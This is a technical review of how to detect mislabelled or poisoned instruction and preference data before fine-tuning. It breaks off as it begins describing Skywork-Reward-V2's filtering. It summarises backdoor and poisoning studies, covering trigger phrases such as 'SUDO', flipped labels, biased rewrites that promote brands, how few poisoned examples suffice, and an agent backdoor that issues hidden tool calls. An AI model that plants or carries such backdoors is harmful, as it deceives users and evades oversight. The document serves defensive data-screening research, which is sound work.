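# Detecting poisoned or mislabelled instruction and preference data before fine-tuning

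## Instruction and preference data, and how they go wrong

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and trains it on a far smaller set of examples to answer requests well. The examples come from paid annotators, users, other language models and public web collections, and hardly anyone reads them all. Some are wrong by accident, and an attacker may have planted others to change what the finished model does. Screening is the search for both kinds before the final training run. How well it can work depends a good deal on the form of the data and how training uses it.

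### The two formats

An instruction pair is a prompt together with the answer that the model should learn to give. Developers train on such pairs by supervised fine-tuning, which is next-word prediction confined to the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

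where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token. Training adjusts the weights to lower this sum. The formula has no term for truth, so the model learns a wrong answer by the same arithmetic as a right one. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, give an example in which the prompt asks for the sentiment of a film review that finds the characters "a bit bland" but credits James Bond with saving the film. The correct answer is "Positive". In the poisoned version the answer is "James Bond".

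A preference pair has one prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 160,000 training pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reprints one in which a user asks why people call Lucifer the morning star. One answer explains that the planet Venus shines in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The other states that Lucifer is a planet. A careful annotator would mark the explanation as chosen. Swapping the two labels produces a label flip, and the flipped pair looks as well formed as the original.

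Developers use preference pairs in two ways. Some train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, and then use the scores to steer the language model. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers $y^+$ (chosen) to $y^-$ (rejected) depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

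with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nobody has to supply absolute scores, only an order within each pair. The difference between the two scores is the reward margin.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the pairs. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, give a loss that for a single pair comes to

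$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to it. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become during that training, and this change serves as the reward.

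Both preference losses have the form $-\log\sigma(m)$ for a margin $m$, and their gradient with respect to $m$ has magnitude $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose a model already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2. The loss is 0.13 and the gradient magnitude is 0.12. If the label is flipped, the margin becomes −2, the loss rises to 2.13 and the gradient magnitude rises to 0.88, about seven times as large. A mislabelled pair therefore influences training more than a correctly labelled one. For the same reason, it tends to stand out by its high loss under a model that has learned the rest of the data.

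### Accidents and attacks

The simplest accident is when an annotator means to choose one answer and clicks the other. Bias is harder to spot because many annotators share it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. They may also favour answers that are long or that flatter the user. Wu trained a reward model on HH-RLHF without swapping any labels, and its scores still rose with the length of the answer (a correlation of 0.16).

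Preference data also contains near-ties. Trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) repeatedly found pairs that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context, and could not confidently say which answer was better. Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to similar answers to similar prompts, and counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator's scores conflicted in more than half of these cases in the PRISM dataset and in about a third in PluriHarms.

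Some errors come from the prompt or from the software. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate the prompts in five public preference datasets. The model rated 35 percent of the prompts in one of them, HelpSteer, as average or worse, often because they lacked context or had an unclear purpose. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by GPT-4, had a scoring bug. According to Wu, correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people noticed the bug only by reading examples by hand, months after release.

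Poisoning is deliberate. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on fine-tuning and reports that researchers most often assume the attacker can tamper with the training data. It distinguishes backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, from a general drift away from safe behaviour, which needs no trigger. The triggers it covers include single odd tokens, long templates, topics and cues in another language.

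Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of poisoned pair for *PoisonBench*, a benchmark of attacks on preference data. In both, they appended the sentence "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger. For the biased-answer attack, they had GPT-4o-mini lightly rewrite the chosen answer to mention a target such as Tesla or Starbucks, and left the label unchanged. For the other attack, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers so that the model would learn to be less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient when the trigger appeared. They preferred to swap answers that were close in overall quality, since such swaps are harder to notice.

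Accidental errors and deliberate poisoning leave different traces. Accidental errors are numerous but mostly unrelated. A competent second judge will usually disagree with the label, and a model trained on the whole set will find the pair hard to fit because most of the other examples conflict with it. Biases shared by annotators are harder to detect this way. If every annotator likes long answers, the second judge may like them too. Poisoned examples have to be consistent to teach a model anything, so they repeatedly pair the same trigger or topic with the same behaviour. Screening can look for repeated phrases, clusters of similar examples or a shared effect on the model's weights. However, a single poisoned example may contain no errors. Wan and colleagues tested poison whose answers were all correct, choosing mildly positive texts that named the trigger many times. A judge asked only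 whether those answers were right would have to pass every one.

### How common error is

The older estimate is that 20 to 40 percent of preference pairs are mislabelled. Gao and colleagues compiled it from published work, in which crowd workers disagreed with the reference labels on 19 to 37 percent of pairs in one test set, and reward models and AI judges mostly had similar disagreement rates. To simulate the effect of these errors, they treated a large reward model's rankings as correct, corrupted labels at rates up to 50 percent, and trained a small language model on the result with DPO. Below 30 percent error, each additional 10 points of error lowered the trained model's win rate against the model before preference training by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45 percent error, the trained model won more than half the time,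 which helps explain why developers have managed with such noisy data.

More recent measurements fall in the same range. Djuhera and colleagues scored both answers of every pair with an independent reward model. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to see. The remaining 20 to 30 percent in the other four datasets is a rough upper estimate of the error rate, since the reward model also makes mistakes and some of the answers are nearly identical.

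HH-RLHF's researchers agreed with its annotators about 63 percent of the time, and the 50 participants Wu recruited agreed with the existing labels 56 percent of the time. Wu takes the 63 percent to imply 10 to 15 percent baseline noise, which seems low. If researchers and annotators err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 63 percent agreement implies an $e$ of about 24 percent. This calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer, which near-ties don't.

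Asking annotators to check their own work may not help much. *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment on choice blindness in which participants picked the better of two answers and then had to justify their choice. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they objected in 9 percent of them. One participant praised the claim that Lucifer is a planet as specific and accurate.

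### How little poison is enough

The figure of about 100 poisoned examples, which people quoted for some time, came from Wan and colleagues. They fine-tuned T5 models on ten classification datasets of roughly 500 examples each, after planting 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labelled positive. On thirteen tasks outside the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model classified negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive 92.8 percent of the time. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6 percent with 100 examples and 77.6 percent with 400. The poisoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

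One hundred examples were about 2 percent of that training set, so it is unclear whether the number or the share of poisoned examples mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is less than 0.1 percent of the largest dataset. The result for pretraining was similar. Inserting 250 poisoned documents was enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, but inserting 100 was not.

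The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings and the behaviour being taught. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell. Souly and colleagues also taught simple behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a harder one, a backdoor that makes a software agent issue hidden tool calls, in 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The poisoned share of the data again explained little. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

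Poisoning preference data may take more examples, though the evidence is less direct because Fu and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the dataset, not a fixed count. They put biased answers in 3 percent of HH-RLHF, or nearly 5,000 pairs. Across 22 models trained with DPO, the trigger raised the rate at which a model mentioned the target by between less than 1 and 82 percentage points, averaged over four targets. Without the trigger, the rate changed by less than 2 points in most models. The effect depended heavily on the choice of trigger. With Llama-3-8b as the model and Tesla as the target, the increase was 6 points for "What do you think?" and 97 for "SUDO". Flipping the labels in 5 percent of UltraFeedback reduced helpfulness in every model but had a much smaller effect on honesty.

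Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly linearly with the share of poisoned data, which they take as a sign that tiny amounts are dangerous. The fitted slopes look milder. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, 0.1 percent poison would multiply the mention rate by about 1.2, and 1 percent by nearly 5.

Adding clean data can even make poisoned examples take effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for prompts that contained the name Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

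Their explanation is a simple regression argument. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links the German habit to the task. Ordinary lists show the task without the habit, so including them shifts the link to the name. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. But a trial run on a suspicious batch by itself could miss the poisoning, and so could a reader who checked the lists one at a time.

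### Why look before training

The usual evaluation after training can miss mislabelled preference data. Wu randomly swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the results. The standard check is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks as the annotators did. For a model with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10 percent swapped, 2.5 at 20 percent and 4.5 at 30 percent, then by 17.4 points, to chance, at 50 percent. The average reward margin shrank much sooner, halving at about 16 percent swapped in that model and at about 33 percent in one with 2 billion parameters.

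The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of the gap. If judges prefer an answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $s$ of labels then flip at random, the preference rate in the training data is $(1-s)p + s(1-p)$. With $p = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, this rate is 0.68, so the ideal margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but the order of the two answers, which is all that accuracy measures, stays the same.

Real models have limited data and do worse than the ideal. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 11 percent of test pairs compared with the same model trained on clean labels. Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. The more labels were wrong, the less the picks improved when scored by the clean model, and at 50 percent they were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number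 of candidates. Statistical tests could detect even 10 percent corruption, but they require several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Wu found that swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the highest margins left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues, however, saw no significant difference between random errors and errors concentrated on low-margin pairs. The results probably differ because Gao's low-margin labels became random, whereas Wu reversed every one, which consistently trains the model towards the wrong preference.

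Backdoors are even harder to catch after training, because the model behaves normally until someone happens to use the trigger. Repair is sometimes possible. Souly and colleagues cut the success rate of their German backdoor to below 30 percent with about 100 further examples, but those examples answered German questions in English, and writing them requires knowing what the model learned from the poisoned data.

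### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector that flags suspicious examples can fail by missing bad ones or by flagging good ones. Recall is the share of bad examples that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and it is what a person who has to read the flagged pile will notice. If a fraction $\pi$ of the dataset is bad, a detector with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ has

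$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The table compares two cases, each with a dataset of 50,000 examples and a detector with 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate. In the first case, 20 percent of the examples are mislabelled, and in the second, 0.5 percent are poisoned. Enrichment is precision divided by the share of bad examples in the whole dataset.

| | 20 percent mislabelled | 0.5 percent poisoned |
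|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | 10,000 | 250 |
| Good examples | 40,000 | 49,750 |
| Bad examples flagged | 8,000 | 200 |
| Good examples flagged | 2,000 | about 2,490 |
| Precision | 80 percent | about 7 percent |
| Enrichment | 4 | about 15 |
| Bad examples missed | 2,000 | 50 |

The examples flagged by the same detector are mostly real errors when it looks for mislabelled data and mostly false alarms when it looks for poison, even though it concentrates poison more strongly than errors. To reach 50 percent precision on the poison at the same recall, it could flag at most 200 good examples, a false positive rate of 0.4 percent.

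Most detectors give each example a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. AUC, which doesn't require a cut-off, is the chance that a random bad example scores as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like recall and the false positive rate, AUC doesn't account for how rare bad examples are. It also averages over every possible cut-off, including many that would flag half the dataset. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a detector works at false positive rates below 1 percent, which are the rates needed when searching for poison.

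Missed examples also matter more in the poisoned case. In the mislabelled case, deleting everything flagged leaves 40,000 examples and cuts the error rate from 20 percent to 5 percent. In the poisoned case, it leaves 50 poisoned examples, which is at the lower end of the range in which Souly and colleagues found that their backdoor worked.

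## Having judges and reward models vote on preference labels

The simplest check on a preference label is a second opinion about which answer is better. With tens of thousands of pairs, that opinion usually comes from a model that scores both answers. If the rejected answer gets the higher score, this counts as a vote against the label. For $M$ models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$, the number of votes against a pair is

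$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[r_j(x,y^-) > r_j(x,y^+)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A majority rule flags the pair if $v > M/2$, and a unanimity rule flags it only if $v = M$. A vote uses only the order of the two scores, so a committee can mix models that score on very different scales. The cost is that a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

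### A single judge

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, had a single LLM judge, GPT-4o, rate both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy, detail and similar qualities. They treated the label as wrong if the rejected answer got the higher rating, so a tie left the label in place. They estimate that judging all of HH-RLHF this way costs about 350 dollars.

LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position. If the chosen answer always came first, a judge biased towards the first answer would endorse wrong labels. Yeh and Li put the two answers in random order, which keeps the bias from lining up with the label but doesn't stop it from distorting individual votes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. One of their stronger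 judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts. With a random order, a judge gets about half of those pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 7 points. Asking in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts avoids the problem but requires twice as many judgements.

Yang and colleagues tested judges on about 2,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The best judge agreed with people on 74 percent of the pairs, and some of the disagreement is probably human error. On LLMBar, where the right answer is clearer, the best judge reached 90 percent. For ordinary chat data, 75 percent agreement seems a reasonable working assumption.

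### Six independent voters

Suppose six voters are each right 75 percent of the time, independently of one another, and they screen 50,000 pairs of which 10,000 are mislabelled. On a mislabelled pair, a correct vote is a vote against the label. The chance of at least four such votes is

$$15(0.75)^4(0.25)^2 + 6(0.75)^5(0.25) + (0.75)^6 \approx 0.83.$$

On a correctly labelled pair, a vote against the label is a mistake, so swapping 0.75 and 0.25 in the formula gives the probability of a wrong flag, 0.038. The majority rule therefore catches about 8,300 of the 10,000 errors and wrongly flags about 1,500 of the 40,000 good pairs. A single voter would catch 7,500 errors and wrongly flag 10,000 good pairs. Requiring a unanimous vote catches $0.75^6$, or 18 percent, of the errors, but wrongly flags only about 10 good pairs.

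A majority vote is suitable for cleaning a noisy dataset, but a unanimous vote is better when each flag must be reliable. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a unanimous vote to get a few hundred reliable pairs to guide training. It samples 256 pairs from a summarization dataset and 512 from HH-RLHF, and reverses a label only if three different language models all judge it wrong. If each model were right 75 percent of the time and their errors were independent, this rule would fix 42 percent of the wrong labels and reverse 1.6 percent of the correct ones.

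If an attacker has instead flipped 250 of the 50,000 labels (0.5 percent) and the rest are right, the majority rule flags about 210 of the flipped pairs. It also flags about 1,870 correctly labelled pairs, so only about one flag in ten is correct.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested committee voting on real data by having eight reward models vote on the preference labels in HH-RLHF. All eight models scored the rejected answer above the chosen one on 7.1 percent of pairs, and between five and seven did so on another 18.7 percent. In one of the unanimous cases, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected answer suggests a bed and toys.

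Three annotators checked the votes by judging 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement. The more models supported a label, the more often the annotators did too. Of the labels that the annotators and all eight models opposed, 64 percent were plain mistakes. The others involved subjective questions, different standards, or two bad answers. Yeh and colleagues' table gives the causes of error within this unanimous group, but later in the paper they describe the 64 percent as the share of human mistakes that fall in the group, which would be recall.

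### When voters share mistakes

The votes on HH-RLHF don't look independent. If 20 percent of labels were wrong, eight independent voters with 75 percent accuracy would all oppose the label on 2 percent of pairs and all support it on 8 percent. The actual figures were 7 and 37 percent. With 88 percent accuracy, all eight would oppose the label on about 7 percent of pairs, but they would split four to four on fewer than 1 percent, and the actual figure was more than 5 percent. Evidently some pairs are easy for all the models and others are hard for all of them.

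Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine language models from seven developers judged 1,000 preference pairs with known answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Kohli computed the correlation between the errors of every two judges and used the average, $\bar\phi$, to estimate how many independent votes the $k$ judges were worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

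Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 92.7 percent of the pairs, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached 99.5 percent. The best judge alone scored 95.5 percent, but identifying it in advance requires some trusted labels.

Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they look. In a second test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. People disagree on some of these items, but the RewardBench result shows that the judges' errors are correlated even when the answers aren't contested.

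Yang and colleagues account for such correlations when predicting the majority's accuracy. For each pair, they draw a single chance of being right that all the voters share, rather than fixing it at $p$. The draw comes from a beta distribution with parameters $ps$ and $(1-p)s$, where $s = 1/\rho - 1$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors. All the voters therefore have a low chance of being right on a hard pair. When the researchers polled the same judge several times, the median error in the predicted accuracy was about 8 or 9 percentage points with the formula that assumes independence, and less than 1 with the corrected formula.

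The table applies this correction to the six voters. At a correlation of 0.4, they are worth two independent votes. The calculation is rough for a mixed committee because it treats all the voters as interchangeable.

| Rule | Errors caught | Good pairs flagged | Precision | Error rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | 75% | 25% | 43% | 7.7% |
| Majority, independent | 83% | 3.8% | 85% | 4.2% |
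| Majority, correlation 0.4 | 74% | 17% | 52% | 7.3% |
| Unanimity, independent | 18% | 0.02% | 99% | 17.1% |
| Unanimity, correlation 0.4 | 46% | 4.6% | 71% | 12.4% |

When voters' errors are correlated, a majority vote of six misses nearly as many mislabelled pairs as a single voter does, though it wrongly flags fewer good pairs. Requiring unanimity catches more mislabelled pairs than it would if errors were independent, because the voters are more often right on the same pairs. But it also wrongly flags about 1,840 good pairs instead of 10.

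Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because people and models tend to struggle with the same pairs. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that human agreement rose from 72 percent on the closest preference pairs to 90 percent on the clearest. Label errors are therefore concentrated in the close pairs, where the voters are also less accurate. If the voters are right on 60 percent of the mislabelled pairs instead of 75 percent, a majority vote catches 54 percent of the errors, assuming the voters err independently.

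Using judges from different developers helped little in Kohli's test. On the sentence task, errors correlated at about 0.39 between judges from different developers and 0.44 between judges from the same developer, and the three most correlated pairs each came from two different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. Weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy among the methods that worked consistently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation among models that are individually accurate, so a committee of top-ranked models may be especially prone to shared mistakes. Adding a different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of judging model.

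Some checks look for contradictions, for example by asking a model to assess both a claim and its negation. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, these checks miss shared errors that are self-consistent. People were more independent than models in Kohli's data, where ten human labels were equivalent to four to six independent votes. Judges built from separate human-checked data may also help. A screener can measure the correlation instead of guessing it, since Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 items with known answers.

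### PrefCleanBench

The broadest test of voting is PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark comparing 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They applied each method to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,000 training pairs about harmful requests) and HelpSteer2 (8,700 pairs). They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen answers and trained it further with DPO. A separate reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored the trained model's answers to test prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

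The committee consisted of six public reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and RewardBench scores between 90 and 95. Scoring HH-RLHF with all six took less than six hours on four Nvidia H200 GPUs. Some of the rival methods select data without checking for wrong labels. Two keep 6,000 prompts, chosen for the number or variety of topic tags a language model gives them. Two others use the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of an answer, which measures how much the prompt helps a model predict it. The reward-gap method relies on models trained on the suspect data.

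Eight of the 13 methods remove the flagged pairs. The other five swap the pairs' labels, which generally gave worse results. The table shows the average reward for the eight that remove pairs.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Unanimity of six | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
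| Single LLM judge | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Prompts with many tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompts with varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| IFD of the chosen answer | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| IFD gap between answers | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |

Majority voting came first on all four datasets and was the only one of the 13 methods to beat no cleaning on every one. Its margin ranged from 2.16 points on PKU-SafeRLHF to 0.14 on UltraFeedback. The reward-gap method and the IFD gap had some advantage, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the pairs and reported the best result.

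When Llama3-8B was trained with seven other preference algorithms, removal by majority vote raised the average reward in 26 of the 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. In one of the two exceptions, CPO on HelpSteer2, the reward fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. The gains were less consistent on other base models. Across Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, phi-2 and Llama3.2-1B, voting raised the reward in all eight runs on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of the eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Voting may therefore not help with a small, carefully annotated dataset.

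Yeh and Li think several judges work better than one because a committee is less exposed to any single model's biases. They read 100 pairs from HH-RLHF on which the committee and the single judge disagreed. Usually the two answers were of similar quality, and often both were harmful. They argue that a single judge still has to pick one answer, so it keeps such a pair about half the time, while a committee's votes are mixed, so it is more likely to remove the pair.

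The arithmetic doesn't support the second part of this explanation. If six voters each decide by coin toss, four or more vote against the label only 34 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single voter. The explanation would work if a three-three tie also counted as a flag, which would raise the rate to 66 percent, but Yeh and Li define a majority as more than half. It would also work if the reward models tended to vote against the labels of such pairs.

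A simpler explanation is that the committee had better members. The single judge was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which rated answers on a coarse scale that allows ties, while every committee member was a reward model trained specifically to compare answers. None of the 13 methods uses one of those reward models alone, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of having six voters from the effect of having better ones. Kohli's RewardBench result, in which the best judge beat the panel, suggests that voter quality accounts for much of the difference.

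### Did voting find the wrong labels?

PrefCleanBench evaluates each cleaning method by the model trained after cleaning, because nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that it therefore can't measure any method's recall or false positive rate. A better model after cleaning is only indirect evidence that the method found wrong labels.

Filtering preference data can improve a model without detecting wrong labels. Keeping only prompts with many tags ignores the labels entirely, yet the resulting model won or tied 76 percent of GPT-4o's comparisons on HH-RLHF, against 70.5 percent for majority voting. On PKU-SafeRLHF the figures were 78 and 77 percent. Some of the gain from voting may also come from removing poor prompts. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged and 50 retained pairs from HelpSteer2, they found that many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts,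 such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request that left out the data it needed, and that some of the flagged labels were correct.

The main grader is also closely related to the committee. The grader, *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, builds on a reward model from the developer Skywork and was trained on HelpSteer2, one of the four datasets under test, according to its model card. Another Skywork reward model sits on the committee. Removing pairs whose labels the committee votes against trains the language model towards the committee's preferences, and a grader with similar preferences would give that model higher scores even if every removed label had been right.

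To check for this, Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models. Majority voting ranked first in six of the eight comparisons. In one of the other two, on UltraFeedback, leaving the data uncleaned did slightly better. One of the extra reward models belongs to the same family as a committee member, so this check is only partly independent.

GPT-4o's comparisons provide better evidence. The same version of GPT-4o, with the same prompt, did both the single-judge filtering and the grading, which should favour the single judge. But the model trained on the single judge's selection won or tied 49 percent of the time on HH-RLHF and 47 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 70.5 and 75 percent for majority voting. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3 points, so these differences are too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. On the other two datasets the methods were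 close (67.5 against 65 percent, and 73 against 77). Similar biases in the committee and the reward model used for grading can't explain the gap on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2.

Yeh and Li ran a small human check of GPT-4o's grading. For 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, people compared answers from the model trained on the majority-cleaned data with answers from the model trained on the original data. Yeh and Li measured how well the people agreed with GPT-4o using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They call the agreement high but don't report the value. With 50 comparisons, even a kappa of 0.7 would have a margin of error of about ±0.2. The check supports using GPT-4o as a grader on one dataset, but it doesn't show whether the flagged labels were wrong.

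In the benchmark, unanimity cut the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority rule raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain, because the pairs that unanimity removes should be the clearest errors, and the majority rule removes them too. Perhaps training on this dataset is unstable. Yeh and Li report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

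### Committees of specialists

Committee members can also judge different qualities. *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* (2026) proposes MPV, in which separate verifier agents assess each preference pair for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness. A pair enters the training set only if at least $k$ of the $n$ verifiers approve it. In tests with Qwen2-7B, training with DPO on the approved pairs reduced needless refusals and made the model more robust to noisy labels. Stricter thresholds had mixed effects on factual coverage and on how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, depending on the dataset.

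The theoretical guarantee is that voting can suppress corrupted pairs exponentially under mild assumptions. In the simplest case, all $n$ verifiers must approve a pair. If each independently approves a corrupted pair with probability $q$, all of them approve it with probability $q^n$. Four verifiers with $q = 0.25$ would admit 0.4 percent of the corrupted pairs. But if each also independently rejects 10 percent of good pairs, only 66 percent of the good pairs survive. Requiring three approvals out of four keeps 95 percent of the good pairs and admits 5 percent of the corrupted ones. The MPV paper calls this the trade-off between safety and retention.

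The exponential rate depends on the verifiers making independent mistakes. If every verifier accepts the same 5 percent of corrupted pairs, adding more can't bring the admission rate below 5 percent. An overlap of this size is plausible, since all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 5.1 percent of the sentence items. Giving each verifier a different question might reduce the overlap. Kohli found that rewording the prompt left the correlation unchanged, but the underlying question stayed the same.

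Specialized verifiers make the approval threshold harder to set. An accurate answer that explains how to do something dangerous should fail the safety check but may pass the other three, in which case a three-of-four rule would admit it. Catching flaws that only one verifier can detect requires unanimous approval, which also discards the most good data. Even then, some poison would pass, because none of the four checks obviously covers the biased answers that Fu and colleagues planted.

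## Checking one source of data against another

Cross-source filtering checks each label against a source whose errors have a different cause, because adding more judges helps little if they all make the same mistakes. The second source could be an annotator who never saw the original label, a model trained on another dataset, or a reference model that has not been exposed to the suspect data.

A model trained on the suspect data can't serve as an independent check on it. Suppose that 300 pairs in a pool of 50,000 concern one company, and an attacker contributed 250 of them with the labels flipped. Then 83 percent of the labels on that topic are wrong, and a reward model trained on the pool will learn to prefer the wrong answers. Training ten such models doesn't help, because they will all learn the same preference. Nor does splitting the pool at random into five parts and checking each with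 a model trained on the others, because every part has about 50 flipped pairs and 10 correct ones. Models trained on the pool can still catch errors that are scattered across topics, because correct labels then outnumber wrong ones on every topic.

It can be hard to tell whether a public reward model is independent. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A screener who checks a public dataset with one of these models may be using a model that was trained on the same data.

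### Skywork-Reward-V2

The AI company Skywork used cross-source filtering to reduce 40 million public preference pairs, from more than 40 sources, to 26 million. The two-stage process started from a small set of human labels.

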